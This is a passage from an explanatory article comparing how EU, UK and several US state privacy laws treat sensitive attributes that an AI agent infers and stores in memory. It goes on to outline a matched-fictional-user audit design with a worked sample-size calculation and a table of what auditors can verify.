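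It isn't clear how the exception would apply to an agent's memory. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a briefing on the package, includes a call for clarity about its scope. If it does cover memory, a company would have to delete "Sam is Muslim" because doing so is easy. Deleting the same information from a matrix of learned numbers might take disproportionate effort, and the company could then limit how the information is used instead. The duty to remove data also begins only when the company identifies it, so a company that never checks what a month of pre-dawn meals implies might never have to remove anything.

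The exception also would not help an agent that needs the attribute for its task, because the February draft excludes such cases. An agent that deliberately recorded Sam's religion to plan Ramadan menus would still need another exception, such as explicit consent. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, argues that the exception would weaken protection for both stated and inferred sensitive data.

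The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that this position would keep the current definition of personal data and allow some use of sensitive data in AI training, with new safeguards. According to noyb's *AI* (2026), the agreed text would also presume that companies have a legitimate interest in processing personal data "in the context of AI". This presumption would matter most for cues that fall outside Article 9.

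Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament settles its position. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. For now, the Court's broad reading remains the law.

### Britain and three American states

Sam lives in Leeds, where the three rulings aren't binding because they came after the UK stopped following new EU case law. UK law has kept the wording of Article 9, but the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), interprets it more narrowly. Under its guidance, whether an inference counts as special category data depends on how certain it is and whether the organisation draws it deliberately. A company can hold surnames that are common in one religious group without treating them all as religious data, unless it holds them because of that link to religion.

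A January 2026 ICO report on AI agents lists the unintended inference of sensitive data as a risk, along with the amount of personal information that assistants gather in one place. The report surveys emerging issues and isn't formal guidance.

California's Consumer Privacy Act explicitly defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws to profile someone's preferences, characteristics, behaviour or attitudes. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that consumers can ask to see these inferences even if the business generated them itself. A later amendment confirms that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it, which makes it harder to argue that a model's weights can't contain personal information.

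But the act's right to deletion covers information that a business collected *from* the consumer, and a business could argue that its own guess doesn't qualify. Consumers can also limit the use of sensitive information, but only if the business collects or processes it to infer characteristics about them. That right may not cover an agent that unintentionally infers Sam's religion while planning dinner, although intention makes no difference under the EU rulings.

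Colorado's privacy rules define a "sensitive data inference" as one that a company makes from personal data and uses to indicate attributes such as religion, health or sexual orientation. In the rules' example, location data becomes sensitive when a company uses it to infer that someone visited a mosque and, from that visit, to infer the person's religious beliefs. The company generally needs consent for such inferences.

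Colorado also has an exception for short-lived inferences about people over 13. The purpose must be obvious to a reasonable consumer, and the company can't use the information for anything else or share it with anyone, including its own contractors. It must delete both the inference and the personal data behind it within 24 hours. This is unusually close to a rule against retention, but an agent that has to keep Sam's Fridays free couldn't rely on the exception, because it needs to keep the cue for more than a day.

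Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company derives from other data, including through machine learning. It defines "collect" to include "infer", so a company that infers a diagnosis has collected it. The company must get consent unless it needs the information to provide something the consumer requested. The act would cover an agent that inferred from an employee's shopping that they have diabetes, but it doesn't protect information about religion.

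| Law | "Sam is Muslim" in memory | Only the three cues in memory |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Sensitive, even if wrong | Probably sensitive in combination, but untested |
| UK | Sensitive | Depends on how certain the inference is and whether the company draws it deliberately |
| California | Personal and normally sensitive, though some rights depend on purpose | Personal, but probably not sensitive unless the company infers religion from them |
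| Colorado | Sensitive if used to indicate religion | Not a sensitive inference until the company makes one |
| Washington | Not covered by the health act | Not covered unless the company uses them to infer something about health |

EU and California law differ most when an agent's memory holds only the cues to a sensitive attribute. An agent that infers Sam's religion afresh for each dinner and never saves it could still break EU law, but a one-off guess that adds nothing to a profile might not count as personal information under California's definition.

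### An audit with matched users

To check what an agent infers, an auditor can create fictional users who differ only in the cues they give, and see whether the agent remembers different things about them or treats them differently. The auditor can't rely on asking the agent what it infers, since models are unreliable judges of their own claims.

One group would make Sam's requests over several weeks. A second group would make the same number of similar requests without the cues, asking for late suppers, recipes without mushrooms and free Tuesday afternoons. It would also help to have a third group give Sam's cues and explain them, as the nurse does by mentioning early shifts and physiotherapy. If the agent suggests restaurants with good alcohol-free drinks to both Sam and the nurse, it is probably responding to the request for alcohol-free recipes. If it suggests halal restaurants much more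 often to Sam than to the nurse, it is probably acting on a guess about religion.

The audit would then have four steps:

1. The auditor assigns new accounts to the groups at random and runs them during the same weeks, in case the company changes its model.
2. Reviewers read every stored entry and count those that state a religion. They also check whether the user or the agent introduced the subject.
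3. A model from another company reads each user's full record and guesses the user's religion. The auditor compares how often it guesses "Muslim" in each group, which removes guesses it would have made anyway, as the control condition in *InferPriv* does.
4. Every user asks for help with the same new tasks, such as a team dinner, a hotel booking and a birthday present. Reviewers who don't know which group a user belongs to mark any reply that caters to a religion.

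The third step will almost always find a difference, because Sam asked the agent to remember some of the cues, so a difference alone doesn't show that the company did anything wrong. The auditor should also have the other model read a minimal record containing only what later tasks need, such as "unavailable from 12 to 2 on Fridays". If the model guesses "Muslim" far more often from the agent's real memory than from the minimal record, the agent is probably keeping more than it needs.

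Testing an agent on fictional users also avoids a legal difficulty. To test it on real Muslims, a company has to know who is Muslim, and a separate EU law on AI lets companies use sensitive data to detect bias only where "strictly necessary" (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). However, scripted users may not behave like real ones, so the rates an audit finds won't necessarily apply to a company's actual customers.

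### How many users an audit needs

Suppose 5% of users without cues receive a reply that caters to a religion, and the auditor wants to detect a rise to 10% among users with cues. The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of users needed in each group:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.05, p₂ is 0.10 and p̄ is their average, 0.075. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the audit would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time if the cues had no effect. The value 0.842 sets the power at 80%, so the audit would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% if it is real. The result is 434.6, so the auditor needs 435 users per group.

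| Rise to detect | Users per group |
|---|---|
| 5% to 20% | 76 |
| 5% to 10% | 435 |
| 5% to 7% | 2,213 |

These should be 435 different users, because running one script 435 times would only show how the agent treats one fictional person. An auditor who tests 20 attributes at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm even if the agent has no problem. Dividing the significance level by 20 corrects for this but raises the requirement to about 830 users per group for each attribute.

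If none of 435 users had an explicit entry about religion, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.7%. That would be roughly 70,000 people among ten million similar users.

### What an outside auditor can't see

An auditor using ordinary accounts can read the agent's replies and any memory the company displays. The auditor can't see hidden summaries or learned numbers, and can't tell which stored passages the system gave the model for a particular reply or whether a deleted entry survives in a log. The company may also change the model during the audit without announcing it.

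The GDPR gives people a legal right to see more than that, because they can request the personal data a company holds about them. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) notes that Uber drivers have used such requests to defend workers' rights. But fictional users have no data protection rights, so an auditor would need real volunteers to make these requests, like those who donated their ChatGPT histories to Dash and colleagues. Even then, a volunteer can't tell whether the company left something out of its response.

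The Digital Omnibus could make these requests harder to use. The leaked draft would have let companies refuse people who exploit their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data", which might include volunteers in an audit. The Council's February draft focuses on cases where the company can show abusive intent, which should make it harder to refuse requests made for honest research.

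A thorough audit requires the complete stored record, logs of what the system retrieved, and a way to rerun a request with selected entries removed. Suppose the agent suggests halal restaurants to Sam. If the suggestions stop when the auditor removes the entry about pre-dawn meals, that entry was influencing them. Because replies vary between runs, the auditor would have to rerun the request many times with and without the entry. EU data protection authorities can audit companies and demand access to their data and equipment, but independent researchers have no such power under the GDPR.

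| Obligation | Can an outsider check it? | Can an auditor with full access check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Store no explicit entry about religion without consent | Only in visible memory | Yes |
| Give people all the data held about them | No | Yes, by comparing the response with the stored data |
| Delete data on request | Only by looking for signs of it in replies | Mostly, if the logs show where copies and summaries went |
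| Keep only the cues that tasks need | Partly | Partly, because someone has to judge what a task needs |
| Avoid treating people differently because of an inferred attribute | For groups of test users | For groups and, with repeated reruns, for individual users |
| Never infer the attribute | No | No |

Even with full access to a model, a regulator couldn't verify that the model never inferred a sensitive attribute, because a probe can neither prove nor rule out such an inference. The regulator could verify that the company doesn't save the model's activations and that the agent's replies don't vary with the attribute.
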